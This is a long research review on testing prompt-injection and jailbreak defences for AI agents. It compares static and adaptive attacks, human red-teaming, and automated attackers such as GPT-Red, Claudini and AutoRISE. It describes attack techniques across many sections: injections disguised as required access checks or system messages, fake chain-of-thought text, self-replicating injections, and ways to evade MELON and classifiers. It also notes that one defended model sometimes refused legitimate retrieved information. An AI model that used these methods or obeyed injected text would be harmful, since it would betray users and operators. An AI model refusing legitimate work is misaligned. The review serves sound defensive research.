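Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues faced this problem with *RAISED* (October 2026), a defence that protects agents from prompt injections in tool results. They trained a copy of a model to respond to material containing an injection as the original model would respond to the same material without it. The aim is for the agent to ignore the attacker's text but still act on legitimate instructions, such as a request to enter a confirmation code.

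In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, banking, travel booking and messaging, RAISED reduced the attack success rate from 39.5 to 1.0 per cent with Google's Gemma model. The agent's task completion rate fell only from 84.5 to 83.5 per cent when not under attack, and rose from 64.0 to 80.5 per cent under attack. All the attacks were static, and the threat model assumes that the attacker cannot see the model's gradients or output probabilities.

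The researchers then tried an adaptive attack, using PISmith's published code and procedure. For most model and defence combinations they tested, the reward stayed at exactly zero throughout training. They wrote that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and left these runs out of their robustness results, although they could have presented them as a perfect score against an adaptive attacker. They limited their claim to static attacks.

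This was the right decision, because a reward of zero means that the attacking model never had a success to learn from. RAISED may be very hard to attack, or PISmith may have been a poor match for these models and tasks. To tell these apart, testers could run the same attack on undefended Gemma, against which AgentDojo's static attacks succeed 39.5 per cent of the time. If PISmith scored zero there too, the problem would be the attack. Testers could also start from attempts that partly work, or reward partial progress. Dhouib and colleagues treated changes to PISmith's procedure as outside the scope of their paper and left robustness to adaptive attacks as an open question.

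The static result isn't enough to answer that question. In the same test with Gemma, an earlier training method called SecAlign++ had an attack success rate of 1.1 per cent, almost the same as RAISED. SecAlign++ was also used to train Meta-SecAlign-8B, which PISmith beat in 87 per cent of attempts. The base models and tasks were different, so RAISED may not fail as badly, but a defence can have a static attack success rate of about 1 per cent and still be seriously weak.

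### The dispute over the attacker's strength

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker who knows how the defence works, following Kerckhoffs' principle, and who has ample computing power. They argue that a defence is not really secure if someone can break it by running a cluster of ordinary graphics processors for a day. Carlini and colleagues make a similar point about limits on attempts, arguing that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps of a gradient attack but not 1,000.

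Bullwinkel and colleagues start from the attackers that companies are likely to meet. They repeat a saying from earlier research by Apruzzese and colleagues, that "real attackers don't compute gradients, they prompt engineer". Apruzzese and colleagues examined 100 web pages that had apparently evaded a phishing detector, and found simple tricks such as cropping or stretching a company's logo. Gradient attacks also usually require full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't give. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore recommend testing simple techniques first, together with attacks on the rest of the system. In one product, they found that an outdated video-processing component could let an attacker reach internal resources. Testing the AI model alone would not have found this flaw.

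They also argue that a defence should aim to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. Theoretical work suggests that if a language model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will make it do so. An attacker with unlimited resources would then beat every model, so a test that assumed such an attacker would not distinguish good defences from bad ones.

The disagreement matters less if strong attacks need few queries, and some do. In the scenarios where the search attack by Nasr and colleagues succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. An ordinary criminal could easily send that many. However, these attackers received a lot of feedback, including the confidence scores of the classifiers they were trying to evade, whereas someone emailing a stranger's AI assistant may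 get none.

Such a person could still practise on their own copy. Three of the four classifiers that Nasr and colleagues tested were not proprietary. Attackers can also reuse each other's work. Yin and colleagues trained their attacking model on 100 examples from one set of tasks, and it then worked on twelve others. Discovering an attack may therefore take far more resources than using it, and a test based on one attacker's resources may soon be out of date.

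Each assumption supports different conclusions:

| Attacker in the test | If the attack succeeds | If the attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the defence and has ample computing power | The defence can be broken, but perhaps only at a cost few attackers would pay | If the testers ran the attack well, weaker attackers with the same goal and route will probably fail too |
| Has limited knowledge, access and money | Real attackers can probably do the same now | Similar attackers will probably fail for now, but better-informed or richer ones may not |

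Testers can avoid choosing a single attacker strength by reporting how the success rate changes as the attacker gains knowledge or attempts. Carlini and colleagues accept that a test's purpose affects its design. They expect a test of a spam filter against outsiders to differ greatly from a worst-case test of a self-driving car's vision system.

### Designing human red-teaming

Human testers also need a threat model, and their results depend on who they are, what they can see and what they are paid to do. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that OpenAI first decides which risks to explore and then looks for people who understand them. Its priorities for GPT-4 included natural science and cybersecurity, while misinformation and bias mattered more for the image generator DALL-E 3. Outside testers may be individual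 experts, academic groups, specialist firms or members of the public in a contest.

Internal teams can start earlier and work on systems that a company can't show to outsiders. External teams bring expertise the company lacks, and their independence makes the findings more credible, but they are only partly independent when the company chooses, pays and instructs them. Ahmad and colleagues also warn of a conflict of interest, because early access to a model may give testers an advantage in their own research or business.

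What testers can learn depends on the version they receive. Testing a model without safeguards reveals its capabilities but not how safe the finished product will be. Testing the released product covers all its safeguards, including the monitoring of users, but by then the public already has it. Testers can run many attacks automatically if they have a programming interface, but they need the ordinary product to see what a normal user would encounter.

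Nasr and colleagues' contest had 40 challenges. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool use as it read their text, which is more than most real attackers see. But the organisers disguised the models' names and did not tell participants which defences might be present. The researchers recommend that company tests give human attackers full details of the defences.

Each successful attack earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it used, and the shortest successful attack on each challenge won $200. This encouraged people to keep looking for new attacks after their first success. Many submissions came from people trying to shorten an attack that already worked, so the share of submissions that succeeded is a poor measure of security. Skill also varied widely, and an average would have included many weak attempts. When comparing people with the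 automated search, the researchers therefore counted a scenario as broken if any participant broke it, and participants broke every scenario.

Under that method of counting, the attacker's budget includes the size of the group and the time it spends. Three consultants working for a week and 500 contestants working for a month could reach different results on the same product, so a report should state the number of people, their experience, their hours and their attempts. Nasr and colleagues note that their participants put different amounts of effort into different scenarios, and that equal numbers of attempts would have made the comparison more reliable.

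Ahmad and colleagues ask testers to record each prompt and reply, the type of risk, its severity and their reasons for the rating. OpenAI can then turn the findings into automated tests and rerun them when the model changes. Testers may spend days reading disturbing material, which can harm them. Ahmad and colleagues recommend informed consent, fair pay and mental-health support, and Bullwinkel and colleagues add that testers must be able to stop when they need to.

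## What happened when published defences faced attackers who adapted?

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published attacks on twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero. The new attacks bypassed all twelve and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. The team, which includes researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, presented the work in 2026 at USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference.

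Some people who design these defences also try to break them. Chawin Sitawarin, a main author of the study, had co-written the paper on StruQ, a defence that the team broke. Another main author, Sander Schulhoff, had written the description of prompt sandwiching that the team tested. In the same month, two designers of a third broken defence, MetaSecAlign, co-wrote a paper on RL-Hammer, an automated method for writing prompt injections.

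### Twelve defences of four types

The twelve were three prompting defences, three training methods, four classifiers and two secret checks. Nasr and colleagues tested four of them with an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning. Two of the four, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were meant to stop jailbreaks. RPO searches automatically for a prompt that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and Circuit Breakers trains the model on attacks. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the attacks succeeded 98 per cent of the time against RPO and 100 per cent against Circuit Breakers. StruQ trains a model to keep instructions separate from data, and its designers test whether an attacker can make the model print a chosen phrase instead of the right answer. The attacking model did this in every case.

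The fourth was Data Sentinel, the defence that uses a secret key. The attacker had to avoid detection and switch the model to a different task, such as from judging a text's mood to identifying spam. The hijacked model did the attacker's task with over 80 per cent accuracy, about as well as a model with no defence. This figure measures accuracy, so it isn't comparable with the other success rates.

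The researchers tested the remaining eight defences on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office, travel and messaging tasks. The static test used one attack template from the benchmark. In the adaptive test, a language model repeatedly rewrote the most promising injections. MetaSecAlign has its own column in the table below because it is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that its designers trained to resist prompt injection. Each cell gives the static and then the adaptive attack success rate, in per cent.

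| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 → 100 | 0 → 75 | 35 → 100 | 5 → 96 |
| Spotlighting (prompting) | 28 → 99 | 0 → 47 | 28 → 99 | 1 → 99 |
| Prompt sandwiching (prompting) | 21 → 95 | 0 → 69 | 25 → 100 | 4 → 99 |
| Protect AI (classifier) | 15 → 90 | 0 → 81 | 31 → 94 | 6 → 94 |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 0 → 71 | 0 → 49 | 1 → 61 | 0 → 64 |
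| PromptGuard (classifier) | 26 → 94 | 0 → 75 | 35 → 99 | 4 → 95 |
| Model Armor (classifier) | 28 → 90 | 0 → 56 | 33 → 82 | 4 → 82 |
| MELON (secret check) | 0 → 89 | 0 → 71 | 23 → 95 | 0 → 84 |

MetaSecAlign's designers had reported a success rate of 2 per cent on AgentDojo's static attacks. The adaptive search raised it to 96 per cent.

The paper reports that static attacks on the two prompting defences succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. The 1 per cent figure is for MetaSecAlign with spotlighting added, and MetaSecAlign already resisted 95 per cent of the static attacks without it. With Gemini, spotlighting lowered the success rate of static attacks only from 30 to 28 per cent. Testers who ran the static attacks both with and without spotlighting would therefore have seen that it added little.

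The results for GPT-5 Mini show why that comparison matters. No static attack succeeded against it, with or without an added defence. A vendor selling a filter for this model could truthfully report that no attacks got through, although the filter had contributed nothing. The adaptive search succeeded in 47 to 81 per cent of scenarios. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would also produce a high success rate against GPT-5 Mini, but they did not test this.

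PIGuard reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks on Gemini the most, from 100 to 71 per cent, but it also reduced the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74 to 39 per cent. With PromptGuard, the agent still completed 72 per cent of those tasks, but the defence barely reduced the success rate of even the static attacks.

The attackers in these tests had large budgets and detailed feedback. The attacking model trained by reinforcement learning also had no safety training, and the researchers gave it the methods section of each defence's paper. An AgentDojo attack counted as successful if the agent did what the attacker wanted, even if it failed to do what the user had asked, which a real user might notice. The success rates are therefore poor estimates of how often ordinary criminals would succeed.

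The rates cannot be used to rank the twelve defences because the tests differed. Results in the same column of the table are easier to compare, but the researchers ran the search only once per scenario and found that results varied greatly between runs. They also left out some tasks when testing Protect AI, because that filter had removed the information the attacker was trying to steal.

### Which assumptions failed?

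Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request, were based on the assumption that an injection works by distracting the model from that request. But many of the successful attacks presented the attacker's action as a step, such as an access check, that the agent had to complete before it could finish the user's task. Emphasising the user's request does not stop this kind of attack, because the model treats the attacker's action as part of fulfilling that request. RPO had a different weakness. Its prompt was optimised against a set of existing attacks and did not stop new ones.

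The training methods relied on the assumption that a model trained on a varied set of attacks would learn to resist others. Most of the successful attacks on these defences used text that imitated messages from the system itself, and the models obeyed it. Nasr and colleagues compare these methods with adversarial training for image classifiers, which gave meaningful robustness only when the training process generated new attacks against the model as it learned.

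A classifier can work only if attacks look different from legitimate text. The search found injections that read like company policies or notes from an event organiser, with no sign that they were meant to override the user. A classifier strict enough to catch these would also block many more legitimate messages.

Secret checks work only if a hijacked model behaves differently during the check. The attack on Data Sentinel redefined the terms of the user's task, so the model could pass the check and still produce the answers the attacker wanted.

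MELON runs the agent twice, once on the user's task and once on a harmless request to summarise what its tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, MELON flags the call because the instruction probably came from the untrusted text. An attacker who knows this can write instructions that apply only when the agent is doing the user's task. With full knowledge of MELON, an attacker's search for working injections succeeded in 95 per cent of scenarios with Llama 3.3 70B. Without that knowledge, it still succeeded in 76 per cent, because some injections happened to work only in the normal run. Keeping the design secret would therefore have provided little protection.

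### How much of the increase comes from adaptation?

Attackers can succeed more often in an adaptive test even if knowing the defence makes no difference, because they may have had more attempts, a better general method or easier targets. Three other studies help to separate these explanations.

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences on 100 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark for agents that use tools. In half the cases, the attacker wanted the agent to do something harmful, such as make a payment, and in the other half to find private data and send it to the attacker. The researchers used two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and assumed the attacker had white-box access to the model, the defence and the prompts.

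Without any defence, plain injections succeeded in 56 per cent of cases with Vicuna and 9 per cent with Llama. Most defences lowered these rates. Zhan and colleagues then adapted gradient attacks to each defence, searching for extra text that would make the injection work. Against a classifier, for example, the text had to fool both the classifier and the agent. These attacks succeeded more than half the time against all eight defences with Vicuna and all six tested with Llama.

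Some of this increase would probably have happened without adaptation, because optimised text is often more effective than a plain injection. The researchers measured this for two of the defences by also trying text optimised against an undefended agent. One defence filters out improbable sequences of words, since gradient attacks often produce gibberish. The other paraphrases incoming text to disrupt carefully chosen wording.

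| Defence | Model | Success with text optimised for an undefended agent | Success with text adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish filter | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Gibberish filter | Llama-3.1-8B | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing | Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 54% |

A tester who used a powerful attack but didn't adapt it would have greatly overestimated the robustness of three of these four combinations. The Protect AI classifier, which Nasr and colleagues later broke with a different method, caught 61 per cent of the plain injections, but only 1 per cent of the adapted ones with Vicuna and 10 per cent with Llama.

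These results come from small models, and the attacker had more access than most real attackers would. But the attacks could have been stronger. Stealing data took two steps, and Zhan and colleagues optimised the text only for the first. On average, adaptive attacks on Vicuna succeeded in 90 per cent of the direct-harm cases but only 68 per cent of the data-theft cases. The researchers also tested each defence alone, so their results do not show how well a combination would work.

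In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) studied attackers without white-box access. They built 21 scenarios in which a model does an office or household job, such as reviewing expenses or controlling smart locks, while an attacker controls some of the text it reads. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each served as both attacker and defender. The defender's only protection was its training and the scenario's instructions. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see the defender's earlier replies, but the defender treated each round as a new conversation.

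In the first round, attackers succeeded in 0 per cent of contests against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1.0 per cent against Gemini. Over 15 rounds, the rates reached 7.9 per cent against Opus, 9.5 per cent against GPT-5.4 and 16.8 per cent against Gemini, and they were still rising when the contests ended. These figures come from the full paper, which revises the slightly higher range of 8.3 to 19.0 per cent in Jain and colleagues' abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026.

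Jain and colleagues ran a separate experiment on three scenarios to test whether the extra attempts alone explained the increase. Attackers in both groups had 15 attempts. Those who could see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies won 13 of 36 contests, while those who couldn't won none of 36, so success in these scenarios depended on learning from failed attempts.

The difference between the first round and the fifteenth may be smaller in other settings, because the researchers revised their scenarios partly to let successful attacks emerge over several rounds. The totals also depend on how success is defined. There were 108 successes in 945 contests under the main rule, and 152 under a broader rule that covered any forbidden information in the output. Some of the extra cases were harmless because the model only repeated a secret the attacker already knew.

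Jain and colleagues also resent the messages from 62 successful attacks. The messages worked in 67 per cent of trials against the model they had originally beaten, but in 12 per cent against the other two models. A static suite of attacks collected from one model may therefore make another look much safer than it is. Which model was more vulnerable also depended on the scenario. Opus leaked a previous user's password in 30 of 60 contests and Gemini in 3, but when the attacker forged an official decision to get a scientific paper accepted, Gemini was fooled in 26 of 60 and Opus in none.

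*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, from June 2026, used two small models to test seven of the defences that Nasr and colleagues had broken. It ran static attacks on 420 AgentDojo cases but adaptive attacks on only 40 of them, because running these on every case was too expensive. This makes the two sets of results harder to compare. For each defence, the researchers took the highest success rate of any static attack and the highest of any adaptive attack. With Qwen3-4B, the average across the seven defences rose from 21.7 per cent under static attacks to 41.8 per cent under adaptive ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 11.5 percentage points.

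The researchers had chosen the 40 cases because a known static attack had already succeeded in them against the undefended model, so some of the increase may have come from using easier cases. Comparing each defence with no defence on the same cases reduces this problem. By this measure, PIGuard still protected Qwen3-4B far less against adaptive attacks than against static ones. It cut the highest static success rate from 46.2 to 5.7 per cent, but the highest adaptive rate only from 57.5 to 50.0 per cent.

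MetaSecAlign did much better in this comparison than in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. The strongest adaptive attack succeeded in 25 per cent of cases with Qwen3-4B and 20 per cent with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 96 per cent for the earlier search against the 70B model. The June attacker was limited to 200 queries per case instead of 800, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since the successful searches by Nasr and colleagues needed a median of 37 queries. The models and cases also differed.

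Another possible reason is that the June attacks were weak. Even with no defence on Llama-3.1-8B, the best adaptive attack succeeded in only 35 per cent of the 40 cases, although a known attack had already worked in every one. PISmith, the reinforcement-learning attack described earlier, succeeded in 5 per cent. An attacker who started with the known attacks should have done much better. Carlini and colleagues describe a similar warning sign, in which an attack fails even with the defence switched off.

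### Defences that have held up better

The same June 2026 paper proposes a defence called RETA. Its designers argue that most defences look for signs of an attack in the untrusted text or in its effects on the model. An attacker can keep rewriting that text but can't change the user's request. RETA therefore trains the model to check, before each action, whether any text it has read is meant to redirect it and whether that action follows from the user's request.

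RETA's designers also tried to make the training attacks more varied. In a preliminary experiment, they had trained Qwen3-4B on injections written by RL-Hammer. The attacking model mostly reused two templates that worked, and Qwen3-4B learned to resist those. But Qwen3-4B became slightly worse at resisting one unfamiliar family of attacks, whose success rate rose from 25.7 to 30.7 per cent. For RETA, they gave the attacking model an extra reward for strategies unlike those it had already found.

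This appears to have helped. With Qwen3-4B, an adaptive search succeeded in 50.0 per cent of 40 cases against a version of the defence trained only on static attacks. Training on more varied attacks lowered the success rate to 17.5 per cent, and adding the reasoning step lowered it to 7.5 per cent, or three cases. None of the six adaptive attacks succeeded more often than this on either model. The agent completed 60.8 per cent of ordinary tasks with the defence, compared with 61.9 per cent without it.

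RETA did better than the seven older defences against the same attackers, which is good evidence that it is an improvement. It is weaker evidence that RETA would resist a determined attacker, because the test was small and its attacks often failed against undefended models too. With Qwen3-4B, the agent also completed fewer of users' tasks during adaptive attacks under RETA (55.8 per cent) than under MetaSecAlign (69.2 per cent). The designers found that the model sometimes refused to use legitimate information it had retrieved. In some of the successful attacks, it correctly described an instruction as untrustworthy but still followed it.

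Jain and colleagues tested a much simpler defence that worked well against some attackers. They added a paragraph telling the model to trust the main part of a document over later additions that contradicted it. In the scenario with the forged decision about a scientific paper, successful attacks fell from 13 in 45 to none. In the password scenario, 18 of 45 attacks succeeded both with and without the paragraph, because that attack did not depend on a false addition. Across six scenarios, the attack success rate fell from 40.7 to 25.9 per cent.

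Giving the defender a memory also helped. In three scenarios, attackers succeeded in 31 of 54 contests when the defender treated every message as new, but only 17 of 54 when it could see the earlier rounds. With instructions adapted to a defender that remembered, attackers won only 8 of 54. An attacker may be able to avoid this defence by starting a new conversation after each failure or writing from a new address.

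Nasr and colleagues left out defences such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. An injected instruction can't add a new step to such a plan, so the researchers' attacks would have been bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They note that this approach works only for some tasks and makes agents noticeably less useful. For example, an agent that has to read an email to find out what to do next can't make a complete plan in advance.

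## Do AI-designed attacks find weaknesses that human-designed tests miss?

Human testers can miss a weakness because they know the right kind of attack but fail to find a version that works on the system they are testing, or because they never think of that kind of attack. Between 2025 and 2026, AI attackers became much better at finding versions that work. There is less evidence that they discover new kinds of attack.

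### From 2025 to 2026

Early automated red-teamers often repeated known strategies or produced new attacks that didn't work, according to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*. By 2025 they had improved but were still less successful than people working as a group. Nasr and colleagues compared human contestants with an automated search on 29 scenarios that both had attacked. At least one contestant broke each scenario, while the search broke 69 per cent and missed weaknesses in the other nine.

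Individual contestants did not have the same advantage. Of the three who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best broke 75 per cent, and the search did better than the other two. The search also had only one run at each scenario, while many people worked on each one independently.

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described an attacking model that the company had trained with reinforcement learning to find flaws in its browser agent. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) introduced a much stronger attacking model, also called GPT-Red, which found successful prompt injections in 84 per cent of a set of scenarios, while human red-teamers succeeded in 13 per cent.

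The scenarios came from a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). OpenAI built a replica and compared human and GPT-Red attacks on one of those models, GPT-5.1.

These results do not measure nine months of progress in AI attackers, because almost everything else changed as well:

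| | 2025 comparison | 2026 comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Eight defences, paired with several models | GPT-5.1 |
| Attacker's task | Make the agent take a harmful action | Under the original contest's rules, make the agent take a harmful action and hide this from the user |
| AI attacker | A general-purpose model that rewrote earlier attempts | A model trained specifically to attack other models |
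| Human attackers | Usually fewer than 500 per scenario | In the original contest, 464 people spread over 13 models |
| Scenarios broken by people | 100% | 13% |
| Scenarios broken by AI | 69% | 84% |

An attack is considerably harder to carry out if it must also be hidden. About 16 per cent of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model in the contest, caused the harmful action, but only about half of those also passed the check on the agent's reply.

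A lack of human attempts could also explain part of the gap, if OpenAI's 13 per cent comes from the original contest. GPT-5.1 joined that contest late and received fewer attempts than any other model. Successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest, so people would probably have found more successful attacks with more time. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of attempts made by human or AI attackers.

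The 2026 comparison shows that human testers can miss many weaknesses. Even if GPT-Red broke every scenario that people broke, it also broke a further 71 per cent that they did not. In a smaller experiment, OpenAI compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5, which it had only instructed to act as an attacker. Both tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios unlike those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in more of them and used fewer tokens, which suggests that its training helped.

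### How GPT-Red learned to attack

OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, in which an attacker and a varied group of defending models learn at the same time. Each training scenario has its own threat model, which specifies what GPT-Red can control, such as part of a web page or the body of an email, and what counts as a successful attack. GPT-Red writes an injection, and a defending model reads it while doing a task for a user. GPT-Red earns a reward for causing a genuine failure. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the original task, so it can't do well by refusing everything. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop working and GPT-Red has to find new ones.

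This arrangement may also avoid the problem that spoiled the adaptive test of RAISED, where the attacking model had no successes to learn from. Defenders that start out weak should give an attacker some early successes. OpenAI spent as much computing power on GPT-Red as on some of its largest runs of post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from general text. The finished attacker could break nearly every model OpenAI tried it on, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases.

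OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on a live agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a close simulation, where it could see which tools the agent used. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three goals. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, made the agent order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order.

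The vending machine test shows that an attacker can develop an attack on a copy and then use it successfully on the real system, whose operator might see none of the failed attempts. Few outsiders would have such an accurate copy, however. The test is good evidence that GPT-Red is dangerous, but not that it can find flaws people would miss, because OpenAI describes no human attempt at the same three goals.

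### Were the attacks new?

OpenAI reports that an early version of GPT-Red found a "novel class" of direct prompt injections, which it calls Fake Chain-of-Thought attacks. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The success rate of these attacks against GPT-5.1 reached at least 95 per cent.

People had used a similar idea in the contest. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the contestants' attacks into 27 strategies, and the one with the highest success rate, also called "Fake Chain of Thought", planted text that resembled the agent's own reasoning. It worked in 4.3 per cent of about 13,900 submissions. That rate isn't comparable with OpenAI's, because it covers many models and attackers of very different skill. The attacks may also have differed, since the contest was about indirect injections and its organisers named the strategies afterwards. But if the idea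 was the same, GPT-Red's main contribution may have been making it much more reliable.

A later discovery raises the same doubt. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had found prompt injections that copy themselves (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). Agents that read one would write it into their own emails and files, where other agents could read it, much as a computer worm spreads. This happened only in simulations. In 2024, human researchers had already described worms that spread between AI agents, in a paper by Cohen and colleagues that the contest's organisers cite.

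The earlier search attack was no more original. Nasr and colleagues looked through its successful injections and noticed no strategy that was completely absent from published research or the internet. People can still be inventive. In the 2026 contest, one person's template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, with only small changes.

### What a failure rate of 0.05 per cent means

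After training GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. The success rate of Fake Chain-of-Thought attacks fell below 10 per cent. On OpenAI's hardest direct-injection benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol had one-sixth as many failures as the company's best model from four months earlier. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no increase in unnecessary refusals, so the model does not seem to have become safer just by doing fewer tasks or doing them less well.

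The 0.05 per cent figure is good evidence that the training worked against GPT-Red, including in scenarios that OpenAI had kept out of training, but much weaker evidence about other attackers. GPT-5.6 learned from the attacks of an already finished attacker, whereas in a normal adaptive test the attacker adapts to a finished defence. Similarly, image classifiers trained on one type of pixel change resisted that type well but did much worse against others.

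A harder test would train a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6, preferably one based on a different model and different methods. If testers showed that this attacker could beat weaker models, but it still failed almost every time against GPT-5.6, there would be better reason to think the robustness was general. The sixfold improvement on the benchmark supports that conclusion only to the extent that the benchmark's attacks differ from those that GPT-Red and its predecessors produced in training. A large supply of training attacks doesn't guarantee robustness, and Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training on more injections left some agents easier to hijack.

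The rate is also an average over all attempts. One failure in 2,000 sounds negligible, but an attacker may be able to try many times. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would be:

1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39 per cent

Real attempts are not independent. The defence might fail in only a few scenarios, and an attacker would then do much better than this in those scenarios and never succeed in the others.

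OpenAI says that as it scaled up self-play, it kept finding new threats that could break existing models. It does not claim that GPT-5.6 has solved the problem, and it plans to train stronger attackers and keep using human and outside red-teamers.

### AI agents that write attack algorithms

GPT-Red writes attacks, whereas in *Claudini* (2026) AI agents wrote the algorithms that search for attacks. The agents worked on gradient attacks that add a short string of tokens to a prompt, starting with 33 published algorithms and their results. In each round, an agent studied the earlier results, wrote a new algorithm, ran it with a fixed amount of computing power and used the score to plan the next one.

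The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an openly available classifier. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 developed attack algorithms using a single harmful request. On 40 other requests, all about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the best published algorithm got 48 per cent past the safeguard. The best algorithms from two separate runs of the agent got 75 and 80 per cent past it.

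The second result involved MetaSecAlign, the model trained to resist prompt injection. The agents developed their algorithms on three unrelated models by trying to make each one produce a random string. The best algorithms then made MetaSecAlign's 70B version print a chosen word in all 50 cases. The best published algorithm succeeded in 82 per cent, even after standard software had tuned its settings.

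These are large improvements on earlier algorithms of the same kind. But they don't show that people had overlooked the weakness in MetaSecAlign, because Nasr and colleagues had already hijacked it in 96 per cent of scenarios with a search that didn't use gradients.

Most of the gains came from combining parts of published algorithms and adjusting their settings. *Claudini* reports few new ideas, and these mostly helped a search escape when it got stuck. Access to earlier human work made a large difference. The study scored algorithms by their loss, which is lower when the target model is closer to producing the attacker's text. Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 0.12 when it started with all 33 published algorithms. When it started with only one, its best loss was 2.12, even though it had internet access and found another published method online. GPT-5.5 did worse in both conditions, with a loss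 of 1.06 when it had all 33 algorithms and 6.03 when it started with one.

*Claudini* suggests that its set-up may have discouraged originality, because the agents could learn only from complete attack runs, whereas a human researcher can test half-formed ideas. It therefore treats the results as a lower limit on what such agents can do.

*AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) used a similar method for jailbreaks, without access to a model's internals. A coding agent repeatedly edited a program that wrote jailbreaks and kept each change only if the program's score improved. On models the agent had not used during development, the resulting prompts succeeded 17.0 percentage points more often than those in the strongest established jailbreak collection. Producing two sets of 200 prompts took about 15 hours and cost $116.

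The agent's attacks succeeded more often when it could change more of the program. Late in a run against GPT-4.1, they succeeded 46 per cent of the time if the agent could change only numerical settings, 64 per cent if it could also add new templates, and 79 per cent if it could rewrite anything. Even with full freedom, each of the eight methods it invented combined two or more of the nine human-designed techniques it started with.

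More recent evidence is less favourable to automated attacks. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, July 2026) tested attacks on two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, running three models. Its system recorded why each successful attack worked and what conditions it needed, then used those explanations to write attacks for new cases. These attacks succeeded in 47.0 per cent of the new cases, compared with 32.8 per cent for AutoRISE, the strongest earlier automated method.

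The researchers also reran the attacks that the three benchmarks' designers had published. Averaged in the same way, these succeeded about 37 per cent of the time, more than any of the five earlier automated methods. On one benchmark they also did slightly better than the new system. The automated methods were at a disadvantage because each had one attempt per case and could not learn from failure. The earlier methods had also used a different AI model to discover their attacks. Still, replacing the published attacks with one of those methods would have revealed fewer weaknesses on average.

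### Automated attack research as a minimum test

*Claudini* proposes that automated attack research should be the minimum a new defence has to withstand. This is a reasonable way to reject weak defences, because if an AI agent breaks a defence, the weakness is real whether or not a person could have found it. The test can also be cheap. AutoRISE cost $116, while the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran had $40,000 in prizes. However, the strongest automated attackers, such as GPT-Red, can be very expensive to train.

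A pass is harder to interpret, because "automated attack research" covers attackers of very different strength. When *Claudini* gave four AI models the same task, three wrote algorithms that beat the best tuned version of the published ones, but the fourth, GLM-5.1, did not. A defence might survive an attack by GLM-5.1 and fail against Opus 4.6, and its developer could still truthfully report that it had passed the minimum test.

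*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated prompt-injection attacker that takes fewer resources to run. It needs no access to the defence's internals and observes only whether its injections succeed. A language model uses the scores of earlier injections to infer the likely type of defence, then writes a new injection. On an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, this raised the attack success rate against the PIGuard classifier from 0 to 28 per cent. Of the five defences that had stopped nearly all static attacks on that agent, only Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls, remained effective.

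AutoDojo can be weak in other tests. *APEX*, a defence paper published in October 2026, tried it on an agent based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and found that the attacker did little better than the original static attacks. Like RAISED, *APEX* left the result out because the attack was too weak to test the defence.

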